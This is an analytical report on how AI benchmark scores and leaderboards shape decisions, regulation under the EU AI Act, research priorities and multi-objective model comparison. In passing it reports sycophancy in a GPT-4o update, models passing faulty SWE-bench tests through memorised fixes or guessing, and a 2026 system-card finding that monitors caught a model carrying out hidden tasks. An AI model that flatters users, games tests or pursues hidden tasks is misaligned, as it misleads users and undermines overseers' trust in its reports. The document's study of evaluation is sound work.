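Two interview studies give some idea of how people use scores. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight in product development or investment, and three in policy. The interviewers asked how participants chose benchmarks, what they used them for, and what risks they saw in basing decisions on them.

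Participants in all three areas used benchmarks to compare models. A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it approved, and one research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. In research, a better score was often enough to count as success. People in product development and policy usually wanted further evidence, such as tests on their own tasks or trials with users. One safety scientist said his team rarely reported a single number because one measure often went up while another went down.

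When the researchers labelled passages in the transcripts, they marked 10 in which a benchmark result directly led to a decision, 14 in which it influenced one, and 2 in which it had no influence. One software developer said he had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark, but his experience may not be typical.

The researchers found participants through professional contacts, referrals and social media. Most were men, and few had decided against using benchmarks. Participants may also have described their decisions as more careful than they were. Many built models or benchmarks themselves, so the study is better evidence about development than about purchasing.

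For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and by referral. Three worked on language processing, two on human-computer interaction, two on systems or privacy, and one in another field. The interviews covered how the participants had last chosen a model, whether a leaderboard had ever influenced a decision, and whether they trusted human votes more than fixed tests.

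Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from other people, and one estimated that these accounted for 90% of their usage. Seven wanted leaderboards to include costs. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes, although five mentioned that someone might manipulate the votes. The three language researchers said that reviewers expected them to compare their work with the best models. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems or privacy faced no such pressure.

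Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough guides. Their data support this less firmly than the paper's title suggests. Five participants knew little or nothing about language-model leaderboards before the study. In their own summary, the researchers recorded scepticism from only six participants and the use of leaderboards to filter models by only three. Those who knew leaderboards well may have both distrusted and used them, but the study can't establish how common this is. One student did all the interviews and analysis, and none of the participants was buying a model for a large organisation.

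### Why people use rankings they distrust

There is a simple reason to use an unreliable ranking: it can still shorten a search. Suppose a company can choose from 50 models but has time to test only three. If it picks three at random, the chance that they include the best one for its purposes is 3/50, or 6%. Now suppose a leaderboard has an 80% chance of putting that model somewhere in its top ten, but is no help in saying where. Testing three of the top ten raises the company's chance to

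0.8 × 3/10 = 24%.

The ranking leaves out the best model one time in five, and its order within the top ten is useless, but it makes the company four times as likely to find what it needs. One of Sadeghi and colleagues' participants described a ranking similarly, as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space". It is consistent to use a ranking as a guide while refusing to treat it as a certificate.

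People also use scores because others expect them to. Hardy and colleagues explain this with a theory that people's adoption of a new technology depends on its usefulness, its ease of use, other people's expectations and the practical support available. Benchmarks did well on everything except usefulness to people in product development and policy. One doctoral student said that researchers run well-known tests "because everyone uses them". Four of the labelled passages concerned customers who had asked for a benchmark, though the participants themselves were not looking for information from it.

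A ranking influences buyers through shortlists even if none of them believes its exact order. If companies test only the top ten models, the developer in eleventh place loses the chance to show how well its model performs, and a small gain in score could be worth a lot of money. How often this happens is uncertain because neither study tracked purchases.

### Evidence from investors

There is less evidence on investors than on users. Hardy and colleagues interviewed one venture capitalist, who considered benchmarks a poor signal of whether a young AI company would succeed and said that public benchmarking had "become like propaganda". This opinion may not hold for investors in large developers, who might pay more attention to rankings or look mainly at revenue.

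Even if highly ranked companies raise more money, that would not show that scores influence investors. A company with a good model is likely to have more customers as well as a higher rank, and investors could be responding to the customers. Better evidence would be investment documents that set a target score, or a comparison of two similar companies whose ranks differed mainly by chance. The clearest links between scores and money are still prizes and research grants, such as the Netflix Prize and DARPA's speech programme, where the sponsor announced in advance what it would reward.

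### Choosing without a public score

Defenders of public scores can point out that buyers would still have to choose without them, and might choose worse. They might choose like the participants in *The Trust Paradox* who didn't know about leaderboards and relied on well-known brands, a vendor's technical documentation or their colleagues. One of these participants picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to become popular in the lab.

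Colleagues' advice can be better than a score if they do similar work, and the participants trusted colleagues more than independent companies or vendors. But this advice tends to favour models that people already use. Several participants waited for others to adopt a new model before trying it. A small developer with an excellent model would struggle to attract its first users this way, whereas a good result on an independent test could at least give people a reason to consider the model.

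Companies advertise the scores that suit them, as Meta did with Llama 4, so buyers who rely on public scores are still relying partly on sales claims. The reply therefore supports independent testing more strongly than it supports any number a developer chooses to publish. It does not require a single ranking either. Five of the eight participants wanted separate results for particular tasks, which would also make buyers less dependent on reputation.

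### Benchmarks and compute in the EU AI Act

A company that doubts a benchmark can run a pilot before it buys a system. Koyejo points out that a regulator usually has no such option. It often needs public, standardised evidence before a system is in use, which gives companies a reason to work towards whatever standard it sets.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It puts extra duties on the providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning that the capabilities of the most advanced models could cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or safety. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

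According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (text as of 27 July 2026), a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria that include its size, training data and computing power, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII*. Article 51 doesn't name a benchmark or set a pass mark. Its only numerical threshold is for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

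The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) defend compute on the grounds that it combines a model's size and the amount of training data into "a single number" that providers can estimate fairly easily. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations. So does one with half the parameters and twice the tokens. This makes compute a composite number with a direct effect on legal duties, although it combines ingredients of training, whereas a leaderboard total combines test results. Two models with the same compute could differ considerably in what they can do.

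The Commission accepts that compute is "an imperfect proxy". In its guidelines, it uses a lower figure, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, and gives examples where the number would mislead. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech is above this threshold but isn't general-purpose, because it can do only one job. The Commission may also consider benchmarks for this decision in the future.

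For systemic risk, the procedure has these steps:

1. Before the main training run, the provider estimates how much compute the model will need.
2. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks.
3. The provider can argue that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risks. To show that it lacks high-impact capabilities, the provider should include actual or forecast benchmark results.
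4. The Commission considers these together with the model's compute and other evidence, and accepts or rejects the argument. The extra duties apply in the meantime.

Benchmarks therefore serve mainly as evidence against the presumption based on compute, and the provider has the burden of proof. The Commission will not exempt a highly capable model on the grounds that its provider has added safeguards, so the test is closer to a threshold than to a weighted average, in which a high refusal rate could offset high capability.

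The standard is partly a ranking. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects the required level to change as models improve. Two equally capable models could therefore have different duties if their providers notified the Commission a few years apart, even though the later one was no safer. This keeps the extra duties on the leading models, but a model's position relative to others can then replace an absolute judgement of risk.

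The procedure also reverses the usual incentive, because a provider that wants to avoid the extra duties benefits from low capability scores. It might choose tests on which its model does badly, or make pessimistic forecasts of its results. The Commission can limit this by asking about the model's design, training and use of tools, and it can withdraw an exemption if the provider's information was seriously incomplete or misleading.

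The Act's *Recital 111* says thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, which is a demanding standard. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, argues that benchmarks can't yet provide legal certainty because they become too easy, change often and follow no standard method. It supports using compute for now, along with a capabilities-based alternative. Providers benefit from predictable rules, but the technical complaint is fair. The Artificial Analysis index had several versions in 2026, and a legal threshold of 60 points would have meant something different in each.

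The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* states that the guidelines are not binding but reflect how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include fines, began on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes that the July amendments delayed many other parts of the Act but left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule.

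Benchmark results also affect how closely outsiders examine a model. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements. Developers who sign its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to have independent evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can claim an exemption if a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. This depends partly on the two models performing comparably on benchmarks. Developers also may not have to publish a summary of such a model's safety report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

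This exemption saves work when a new model is only a slight variation on an old one. But similar benchmark scores are good evidence of similar safety only if the tests cover the relevant dangers and someone compares the scores test by test. A model that was 10 points worse at coding and 10 points better at designing pathogens would have the same average as its predecessor but would be a much stronger candidate for an outside evaluation.

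## How scores change what is measured and valued

An average in which ten points of pathogen design can offset ten points of coding treats the two abilities as amounts of the same thing. Sociologists call this commensuration, the comparison of different things by a common metric. Other examples are pricing haircuts and rice in the same currency and marking essays and equations on the same scale.

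Commensuration, which means putting different qualities on one scale, need not affect what anyone does. A company could score its models' coding and safety on one scale, file the result and carry on as before. Reactivity is a change in people's behaviour caused by being measured. For example, the company might move staff from safety to coding because customers read the score. Value capture goes further and replaces people's richer values with the measure. The staff would then take "a better model" to mean one with a higher score. An outsider who saw only the transfer of staff could not tell whether anyone's values had changed.

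### Deciding that things can be compared

Most arguments about composite scores are about the weights, but some people object to the common scale itself. Changing the weights would not satisfy someone who says that no gain in coding can make up for help with designing a pathogen, because any weight on coding would still let a large enough gain offset the harm. This is one reason sociologists study commensuration as a form of power. Whoever sets up the scale decides that one quality may be traded for the other, and people can contest that decision by calling the two incommensurable.

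Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, a commentary on benchmarking in machine learning, agrees that such scores are reductive but points out that their purpose is to summarise. Researchers don't seem to mind much, because a single number helps them to focus. This is a fair defence of a score that researchers use to choose between experiments, but a weaker one when the score helps to decide whether a model is safe to release, since the people the model might harm gain little from the researchers' focus.

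### What rankings did to law schools

*Rankings and Reactivity*, a 2007 article by Espeland and Sauder, is the best-known study of reactivity, the way people change their behaviour when others evaluate them. It examines the effects of the U.S. News & World Report rankings on American law schools.

Before the rankings, law schools had quite different missions, such as academic research, corporate law, or serving poor communities nearby. According to *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024), which draws on Espeland and Sauder's later book, the ranking formula depended mainly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs. A school that kept to a mission outside the formula usually dropped in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants. Most schools eventually gave up their distinctive missions.

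Losing applicants pushes a school toward measured work more strongly than an ordinary bonus would. With fewer strong applicants, the school will probably admit students with lower test scores, which lowers its rank again the next year. Arena has a similar loop, because it shows highly ranked models more often and so gives their developers more data.

The Spokane Journal of Business article *Law schools try to bend published rankings, study finds* reports that some schools manipulated their statistics, while others set or redefined their goals to suit the rankings. Manipulating statistics leaves a school largely unchanged, but redefining its goals changes the school itself, even if every statistic it reports is accurate.

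People responded to the rankings without having to believe in them. ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* describes interviews with 137 administrators and faculty members, which found that many schools spent heavily to improve their rank. Contexts' *Rating the Rankings* adds that most educators criticise the methods of such rankings and resent their influence, but cannot safely ignore them. Interviews are good evidence of why people say they changed course, but weaker evidence of what the schools would have done without a ranking, since employers and donors might have pushed them in the same direction.

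AI developers react to scores too, as Meta's special version of Llama 4 Maverick showed. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and concluded that benchmarks help shape AI as well as describe it, because developers train and adjust their models with the tests in mind. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. They deliberately chose publications about the limitations of benchmarks, so their review is more useful for identifying problems than for judging how common they are.

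### When the measure takes over

The philosopher Nguyen begins with two friends of a relative who wore step counters on a long holiday in Europe. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. The step count was just clearer than anything else they had to consider, and Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

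His definition of value capture has three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present a simplified version of those values, such as a number.
3. They adopt this version without adapting it, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that area.

People can use a simple measure without undergoing value capture. Someone who wants to feel fitter might aim for a number of steps, then ask after a few months whether they feel any better, and drop the target if they don't. They are still judging the target by the richer value. Nguyen contrasts this with "application capture", in which people describe their values as they always did but judge success by the measure. An academic might sincerely say that she cares about truth, and still judge each of her articles by how often others cite it.

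In the law-school case, Nguyen accepts that administrators may have kept their old values and changed the schools' priorities in response to bad incentives, which would not be value capture. He thinks many students were captured, because they took it for granted that they should get into the "best" school and let the ranking define "best". This is plausible, but employers also care about rank, as he acknowledges, so a student who talks only about rankings might be thinking about jobs.

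His example of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, avoids some of this difficulty. The committee behind the index published a long report on how much the ranking oversimplified, but most people ignored it. Governments became very keen to move up, although the index carried no concrete reward. A better position might still impress voters or other governments, so the case does not completely separate wanting a higher rank from wanting what it brings.

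### The pursuit of the state of the art

In machine learning, "state of the art" means the best score so far on a benchmark. Campolo offers two hypotheses about how pursuing such scores sets research priorities, one of which he calls "normalizing research". AI has a long history of bitter disputes over theory, for example between supporters of neural networks and supporters of symbolic, rule-based systems. A shared benchmark lets researchers put such disputes aside and work on raising the score. A project that improves on the record then becomes easier to justify than one that questions the task.

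The pressure to test speech systems came first from sceptical funders, and later from the researchers themselves. The linguist Mark Liberman, whom Campolo cites, compared the researchers' constant testing of their own systems to gambling and called it "addictive". If he is right, researchers had come to enjoy a method meant to supervise them. But they may have enjoyed it because it helped them build better systems, in which case the benchmark still served their own goals.

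Campolo's other hypothesis is "extrapolation". When models get close to the maximum score on a benchmark, researchers usually make a harder one, so that scores can keep rising in small steps. People come to expect the next few years to look like the last few, with new records on similar tasks. Campolo considers this view surprisingly conservative for a field known for grand predictions, though he admits that it coexists with talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which looks much further ahead.

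Both hypotheses explain why people might keep following a score after the original funder has gone, which a model of rewards leaves out. But Campolo presents them as ideas for further study, and he doesn't measure how often researchers dropped a project because it couldn't produce a record.

### Benchmarks as audits

In *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, Hua and Raley (2026) see benchmarks as part of what the scholar Michael Power called the audit society, in which managers run institutions through performance indicators and quality checks. In such a society, outsiders who can't judge a practice ask for numbers. The people inside reorganise the practice to supply those numbers, then begin to work towards them. DARPA's shared tests fit this description. Today, safety benchmarks and disclosure documents assure outsiders that a new model is under control, whether or not the tests cover the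 important risks.

Hua, who works at the data company Scale AI, and Raley, a professor of English, are most concerned about language. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote a news story about a herd of four-horned unicorns in the Andes. A computer can calculate how improbable the wording is, but Hua and Raley argue that the calculation can't show whether the unicorns are a mistake or an invention. They claim that the training of modern assistants suppresses the unicorns and a made-up legal citation alike.

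That claim is too strong. As they explain themselves, the software that scores replies during training takes the prompt into account, so it can give the unicorns a high score after a request for a story and the citation a low one after a legal question. Their argument works better for qualities that no single reply can have, such as variety. In a study by Wenger and Kenett that they cite, 22 models did as well as people on creativity tasks when judged one answer at a time, but their answers were much more alike than people's. Telling the models to be original raised their individual scores without widening the range of ideas. An average of those scores would not reveal the similarity. The study doesn't establish that scoring made the models alike, since they may have learned from much of the same text.

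Hua and Raley accept that optimisation suits tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a new algorithm. If the audit argument is right, developers are likely to prefer reporting results on such tasks. This prediction can be tested against a record of their announcements.

### What developers announced in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reviews the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Mistral. It records 231 benchmarks and sorts them by what their creators claimed to measure.

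Mathematics made up 41.7% of the total for the 15 most popular benchmarks. This is a share of category labels, as a benchmark could have several, and 10 of the 24 labels were for mathematics. The ten benchmarks contain very different amounts of it:

| Benchmarks labelled as mathematics | Mathematical content |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025, MATH | All of it |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41% of questions |
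| MMLU-Pro | 11% of questions |
| MMLU, MMMLU, MMMU | Part of a broader science category |
| GPQA Diamond | None listed (chemistry, physics and biology) |

Four of the top 15 tests, or 27%, are entirely mathematics, which is still a lot for one subject. Another three test coding. Competitions supply ready-made mathematics problems, and software can check a numerical answer or run a program. In the most popular tests of general knowledge, about 30% of the questions are on science and 3% on art and design, although the tests' creators claim to measure knowledge or reasoning broadly.

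A preference for subjects that are easy to score could explain these figures, but so could the fact that many customers want help with code and researchers often treat mathematics as a sign of reasoning ability. As 2025 went on, developers highlighted mathematics and coding less often and tests of agents more often. All 12 benchmarks of strategic planning in the dataset were new that year. Planning seems harder to score than arithmetic, so ease of scoring can't be the only thing that guides developers.

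The dataset is harder to reconcile with the idea that a single score dominates. Of the benchmarks in it, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in just one release. The most widely used test, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues analysed. If announcements had included it independently at that rate, any two would both have reported it only about 22% of the time.

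The 63.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most tests can have a single user even when developers mostly report the same ones. If ten developers all reported the same five tests and each added two that nobody else used, 20 of the 25 tests (80%) would have a single user, yet five of every seven results would come from the shared tests. The 46.8% figure is better evidence because it shows that no test was close to universal. Still, about three-quarters of the announcements included at least one of the five most popular general-knowledge tests, so developers had some common ground.

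Developers also have more control over their scores than law schools had over their rankings. Industry supplied 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors and universities 39.0%, and the industry share rose to 49.3% for benchmarks published in 2025. Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models. They can also change what a result appears to mean. LiveCodeBench is a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

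Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks flexibly to tell a story about progress. An independent leaderboard could still rank models together after their release, and a developer might work towards that ranking without mentioning it in the release announcement. The announcements are therefore better evidence of how companies market their models than of the targets they set internally.

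None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety or bias. This doesn't mean that developers had stopped testing for safety, because they usually report those results in separate documents called model cards, which the researchers left out. Other people were also building safety tests. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which about 46% of the safety benchmarks dated from 2023. Developers seem to have thought that safety scores would interest readers of a model card more than readers of an announcement.

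### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, was the seventh most popular benchmark in Baack and colleagues' data. In February 2026, according to The Decoder, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the benchmark's tasks had also appeared in leading models' training data.

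The percentage corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that repaired every program correctly but failed all of those tests would score 83.6%, and it could score higher only by passing faulty tests as well. For example, a test for a bug fix might require a new function to have a particular name that the instructions never mention. A good engineer would probably fail, but a model could pass if it had seen the original fix in training or had learned to guess what such tests require. Developers who kept trying to raise the score would then be rewarding memory and guesswork along with programming. The two leading systems that Huang compared were only two tasks apart, so the faulty tests could easily have decided their order.

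OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later in 2026 it withdrew its support for that benchmark too. Like its predecessor, SWE-bench Pro gives models problems from real software and marks their solutions by running tests. It was harder, but its tests could still reject good solutions. The switch fits Campolo's idea of extrapolation. Lotfi and colleagues similarly complain that researchers replace benchmarks that are no longer useful without asking whether the approach to evaluation still makes sense.

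There are good reasons to keep the format, though. Running a program is faster and cheaper than asking engineers to read it, and the result doesn't depend on who is marking. Other formats are in use. FrontierCode's standard, for example, is whether a project's maintainers would accept the change.

The withdrawals also count against Hua and Raley's claim that the new system of judgement "admits no appeal", since OpenAI inspected a benchmark, found it faulty and said so publicly. But developers don't always drop a benchmark when someone finds faults in it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of that benchmark in Baack and colleagues' data came after that report. The exam was new in 2025 and might have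 spread even faster without the criticism, but the faults didn't stop developers from using it.

### Captured values or strategic compliance

A developer that chases a score might do so only for the customers and attention it brings, which is strategic compliance. To see why this is hard to tell apart from value capture, suppose that a developer's effort depends on

r + c

where r is what outsiders give it for each extra point, and c is how much it values the point for its own sake. A developer with r = 3 and c = 0 is purely strategic. One with r = 1 and c = 2 is mostly captured, but it puts in exactly the same effort. The difference would appear only if the outside reward changed. If r fell to zero, the strategic developer would stop and the captured one would carry on.

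This test is hard to apply to AI companies because a high rank on a prominent leaderboard nearly always brings some attention. The closest historical case is the speech-recognition laboratories that joined DARPA's evaluations without its funding. They evidently wanted something other than money, but it could have been either useful feedback or a reputation among their colleagues.

A company's willingness to give up a benchmark is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's withdrawals could fit the controlled use that Nguyen describes, in which someone checks a measure against a richer goal and drops it when it fails. But a company that cared only about being first would also abandon a test once it could no longer show a lead, and compete on the next one. In that case, the captured value would be the top position, and changing benchmarks would not change that.

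A company reveals more about its values when it accepts a lower score for the sake of something else. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA. This is some evidence that accuracy scores had not completely replaced honesty among the company's values, though fewer errors are also good for business.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best candidate for a case of application capture, because OpenAI's written rules still discouraged sycophancy while its managers used A/B tests to decide whether the model was good. The company later changed its release process, as one would expect if its wider values had survived. But commercial pressure could explain the original decision just as well.

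Interviews are of limited help because application capture leaves people's stated values unchanged. Researchers subject to it may still sincerely say they distrust rankings. It would be more useful to follow the same researchers over several years and record which projects they chose when no score was at stake. None of the studies described here does this, so the evidence that scores change behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that they change values.

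A field's priorities can also shift without anyone's values changing, because some researchers leave and those who remain may have liked benchmarks all along. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the NeurIPS conference began by bringing together neuroscientists, physicists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists, but most of these disciplines are now at its margins. They argue that people who lack the computing power or engineering support to compete on benchmarks may leave before anyone rejects their work.

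How to change the outcome depends on which explanation is right. If developers are complying strategically, changing what customers and funders reward should be enough to redirect them. If they have come to value the score itself, many will keep pursuing it after the rewards change. And if the people who cared about other things have left, the field would have to bring them back or train replacements.

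## Ways to report and decide on several objectives

Customers and funders who want developers to work on more than one score need another way to compare models. They can read the results separately, plot them against each other, combine them with their own weights, or rule out any model that misses a minimum. Models A and B from the earlier example scored 80 and 90 on coding, 60 and 70 on factual accuracy, and 90 and 65 on refusing harmful requests. These methods treat them quite differently:

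| Method | What it keeps | What it costs | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of separate results | Every result, in its own units | Readers have to weigh the results themselves | A leads on refusals, B on the other two |
| Pareto plot | The models that are Pareto-optimal | Someone has to measure every model in the same way | Both stay in |
| Weights set by the user | One ranking for each set of priorities | Users have to know what they would trade | A wins if refusals have a weight above 2/7 |
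| Gate of 80 on refusals | Whether each model meets the minimum | Someone has to set the minimum and enforce it | Only A stays in |

### Tables and Pareto plots

Search systems are a good test of these methods because their costs vary enormously. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2022) collected published results on MS MARCO, a benchmark for finding passages that answer a query. On each query, a system scores 100 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage in its results (100 for first place, 50 for second), or zero if none of the top ten passages is relevant. The paper estimated costs from the price of renting the smallest suitable cloud computer.

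| System | Average score | Cost per million queries | Pareto-optimal in this list |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | about 19 | $0.04 | Yes |
| BT-SPLADE-S | 35.8 | $0.07 | Yes |
| BT-SPLADE-M | 37.6 | $0.14 | Yes |
| BT-SPLADE-L | 38.0 | $0.45 | Yes |
| DESSERT | 37.2 | $1.37 | No |
| SPLADEv2-distil | 36.9 | $3.08 | No |
| PLAID ColBERTv2 | 39.4 | $4.03 | Yes |
| ANCE | 33.0 | $10.20 | No |
| ColBERTv1 | 36.1 | $183.60 | No |

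A ranking by accuracy puts ColBERTv1 just above BT-SPLADE-S, although ColBERTv1 costs about 2,600 times as much. A Pareto plot rules out ColBERTv1 without anyone having to weight cost against accuracy, because BT-SPLADE-M is both cheaper and more accurate. The plot also shows how much further accuracy costs. Moving from BT-SPLADE-S to BT-SPLADE-M adds about 4 cents per million queries for each extra point, while moving from BT-SPLADE-L to PLAID ColBERTv2 adds about $2.56. A small website might be willing to pay that, but a company with a billion queries a month would spend another $3,580 a month for 1.4 points.

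The plot depends on measurements that researchers often don't report. A system called CoT-MAE matched PLAID ColBERTv2's score of 39.4, but its developers didn't report its speed or the hardware they used, so nobody could place it on the plot. Even reported figures can be hard to compare. For example, two papers timed SPLADEv2-distil at 220 and 691 milliseconds per query.

Pareto plots also rule out fewer models as objectives are added. If the results of 20 models on different objectives were unrelated, on average about 4 of the models would be Pareto-optimal with two objectives, 7 with three and 14 with five. There would be fewer Pareto-optimal models if the objectives were correlated, and more if they conflicted.

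### Weights set by the user

Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, built a leaderboard that lets readers change the weights and see the ranking update. The score, called the Dynascore, first converts every metric into units of performance, such as accuracy:

1. Sort the models by performance.
2. For each pair of neighbours, divide the difference on the other metric by the difference in performance, ignoring the sign.
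3. Average these ratios to get an exchange rate, e.
4. Divide each model's result on the metric by e, and take the weighted sum over all metrics.

By default, performance gets half the weight and the other metrics share the rest. For A and B, with coding as the measure of performance, the exchange rate for refusals is 25/10 = 2.5, and the rate for factual accuracy is 10/10 = 1. The Dynascores are

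A: 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 60/1 + 0.25 × 90/2.5 = 64

B: 0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 70/1 + 0.25 × 65/2.5 = 69.

If B's refusal score fell from 65 to 15, the exchange rate would rise to 7.5 and the scores would be 58 and 63, so B would still lead by 5 points. With only two models, B's lead doesn't depend on the size of the gap on refusals. Including more models would weaken this effect, but a metric on which models differ widely would still count for less per point. Adding a model can also change the exchange rate, and therefore how the existing models rank.

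The conversion assumes that developers' past trade-offs are a reasonable first guess at what users want, and Ma and colleagues present it as a starting point that users should adjust. They used it instead of averaging standardised scores because they found that, on hate-speech detection, averaging would have ranked a program that gives every text the same label just above DeBERTa, the most accurate model.

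The Dynascore still has some of that problem. On sentiment analysis, the same kind of program scored slightly higher than a simple model called FastText, even though FastText was 17 points more accurate. The fairness and robustness metrics check whether a model changes its answer when someone swaps a name or adds a typing error, so a program that never changes its answer gets 100 on both. When Ma and colleagues moved weight to speed and memory, FastText rose from last of seven to third.

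Users don't need exact weights if the same model wins across a wide range of them. Santhanam and colleagues ran several search systems on the same machines and calculated Dynascores for many combinations of weights on accuracy, cost and speed. On MS MARCO, versions of ColBERTv2 generally won if accuracy mattered most, and BT-SPLADE-L generally won if cost and speed mattered much more. BM25 won only if accuracy had practically no weight. A leaderboard could publish these ranges, as with the 2/7 for A and B, and buyers would only have to decide which range matched their priorities.

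### Minimum requirements

A gate of 80 on refusals would exclude model B even if its coding score rose to 100. The gate doesn't distinguish a model that refuses 81% of harmful requests from one that refuses 99%, so it works best with a ranking of the models that pass.

Santhanam and colleagues suggest two versions of this for search systems. A leaderboard can cap the cost and rank by accuracy, or set a minimum accuracy and rank by cost. In the table above, a cap of $1 selects BT-SPLADE-L, and a minimum score of 37 selects BT-SPLADE-M. A slightly higher minimum can select a much more expensive system. Raising it from 38 to 38.1 would replace a system that costs $0.45 with one that costs $4.03.

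A real model can pass or fail the same gate depending on the test. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of harmful requests in a test of cyber-related coding and 79.5% of 112 harmful tasks in a test where it controlled a computer. These tests left out the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. With a gate of 80%, the model would pass on coding and fail on computer use by about one task.

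A refusal gate also needs to be paired with a measure of how often the model helps with permitted requests, since a model that refused everything would score 100 on refusals. Anthropic reports both rates for its coding test, in which Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones.

### Shortlists

When objectives conflict and nobody has agreed on weights, Gordienko and colleagues recommend comparing the models in pairs. A model wins a comparison if it is ahead on more metrics. They first check for patterns, such as single-peakedness, that guarantee a consistent ranking. If there are none, they continue as follows:

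1. Check whether the pairwise results happen to form a consistent ranking. If so, report it.
2. If they don't, check whether one model beats every other.
3. If no model does, find the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside the group. Report this shortlist with the conflicting results inside it, and choose from it according to the application's priorities.

They tried this on the 80 OpenML datasets, comparing seven older machine-learning methods on accuracy, training time and prediction time. The ranking was consistent on 40 datasets, and one method beat all the others on another 21. For 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist excluded at least one of the seven methods, but possibly only one.

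The procedure found a single winner on 61 of the 80 datasets, although only 40 had a full ranking. Winners were also more stable than rankings when the researchers repeatedly resampled the test questions, using HELM's results on accuracy, time and answer length. Where there had been a consistent ranking, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples on average, but the full order stayed the same in only 75.6%. A buyer who needs one model can therefore sometimes choose it from data that don't support a full ranking.

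A model can win these comparisons and still be a poor choice. Two of the three OpenML metrics measure time, so a model that was fastest at both training and prediction would beat every other even if its answers were useless. Gordienko and colleagues allow for weights by counting a metric more than once. But if accuracy counts twice, a more accurate model only ties with one that is faster at both training and prediction, and if it counts three times, the more accurate model always wins, however slow it is.

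Between A and B, the procedure selects B, which leads on two of the three metrics. Anyone who considers B's refusal score unacceptable would have to apply the gate first.

### Release decisions in 2026

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is a practical example of separate thresholds. In its own summary of the model's system card, a document about capabilities and safety tests, the company gives these judgements:

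| Risk | Main evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts in ways Anthropic did not intend | Monitors that could read its reasoning almost always caught it carrying out hidden tasks | Risk is low |
| It can do the work of Anthropic's researchers | It scored 55.8% on an internal engineering test, where Anthropic would expect 85% from such a model | Below the threshold |
| It helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | It is about as capable as earlier models that Anthropic treated as able to do this | Treated as over the threshold |
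| It helps develop new weapons of these kinds | Experts found that it struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors | Below the threshold |

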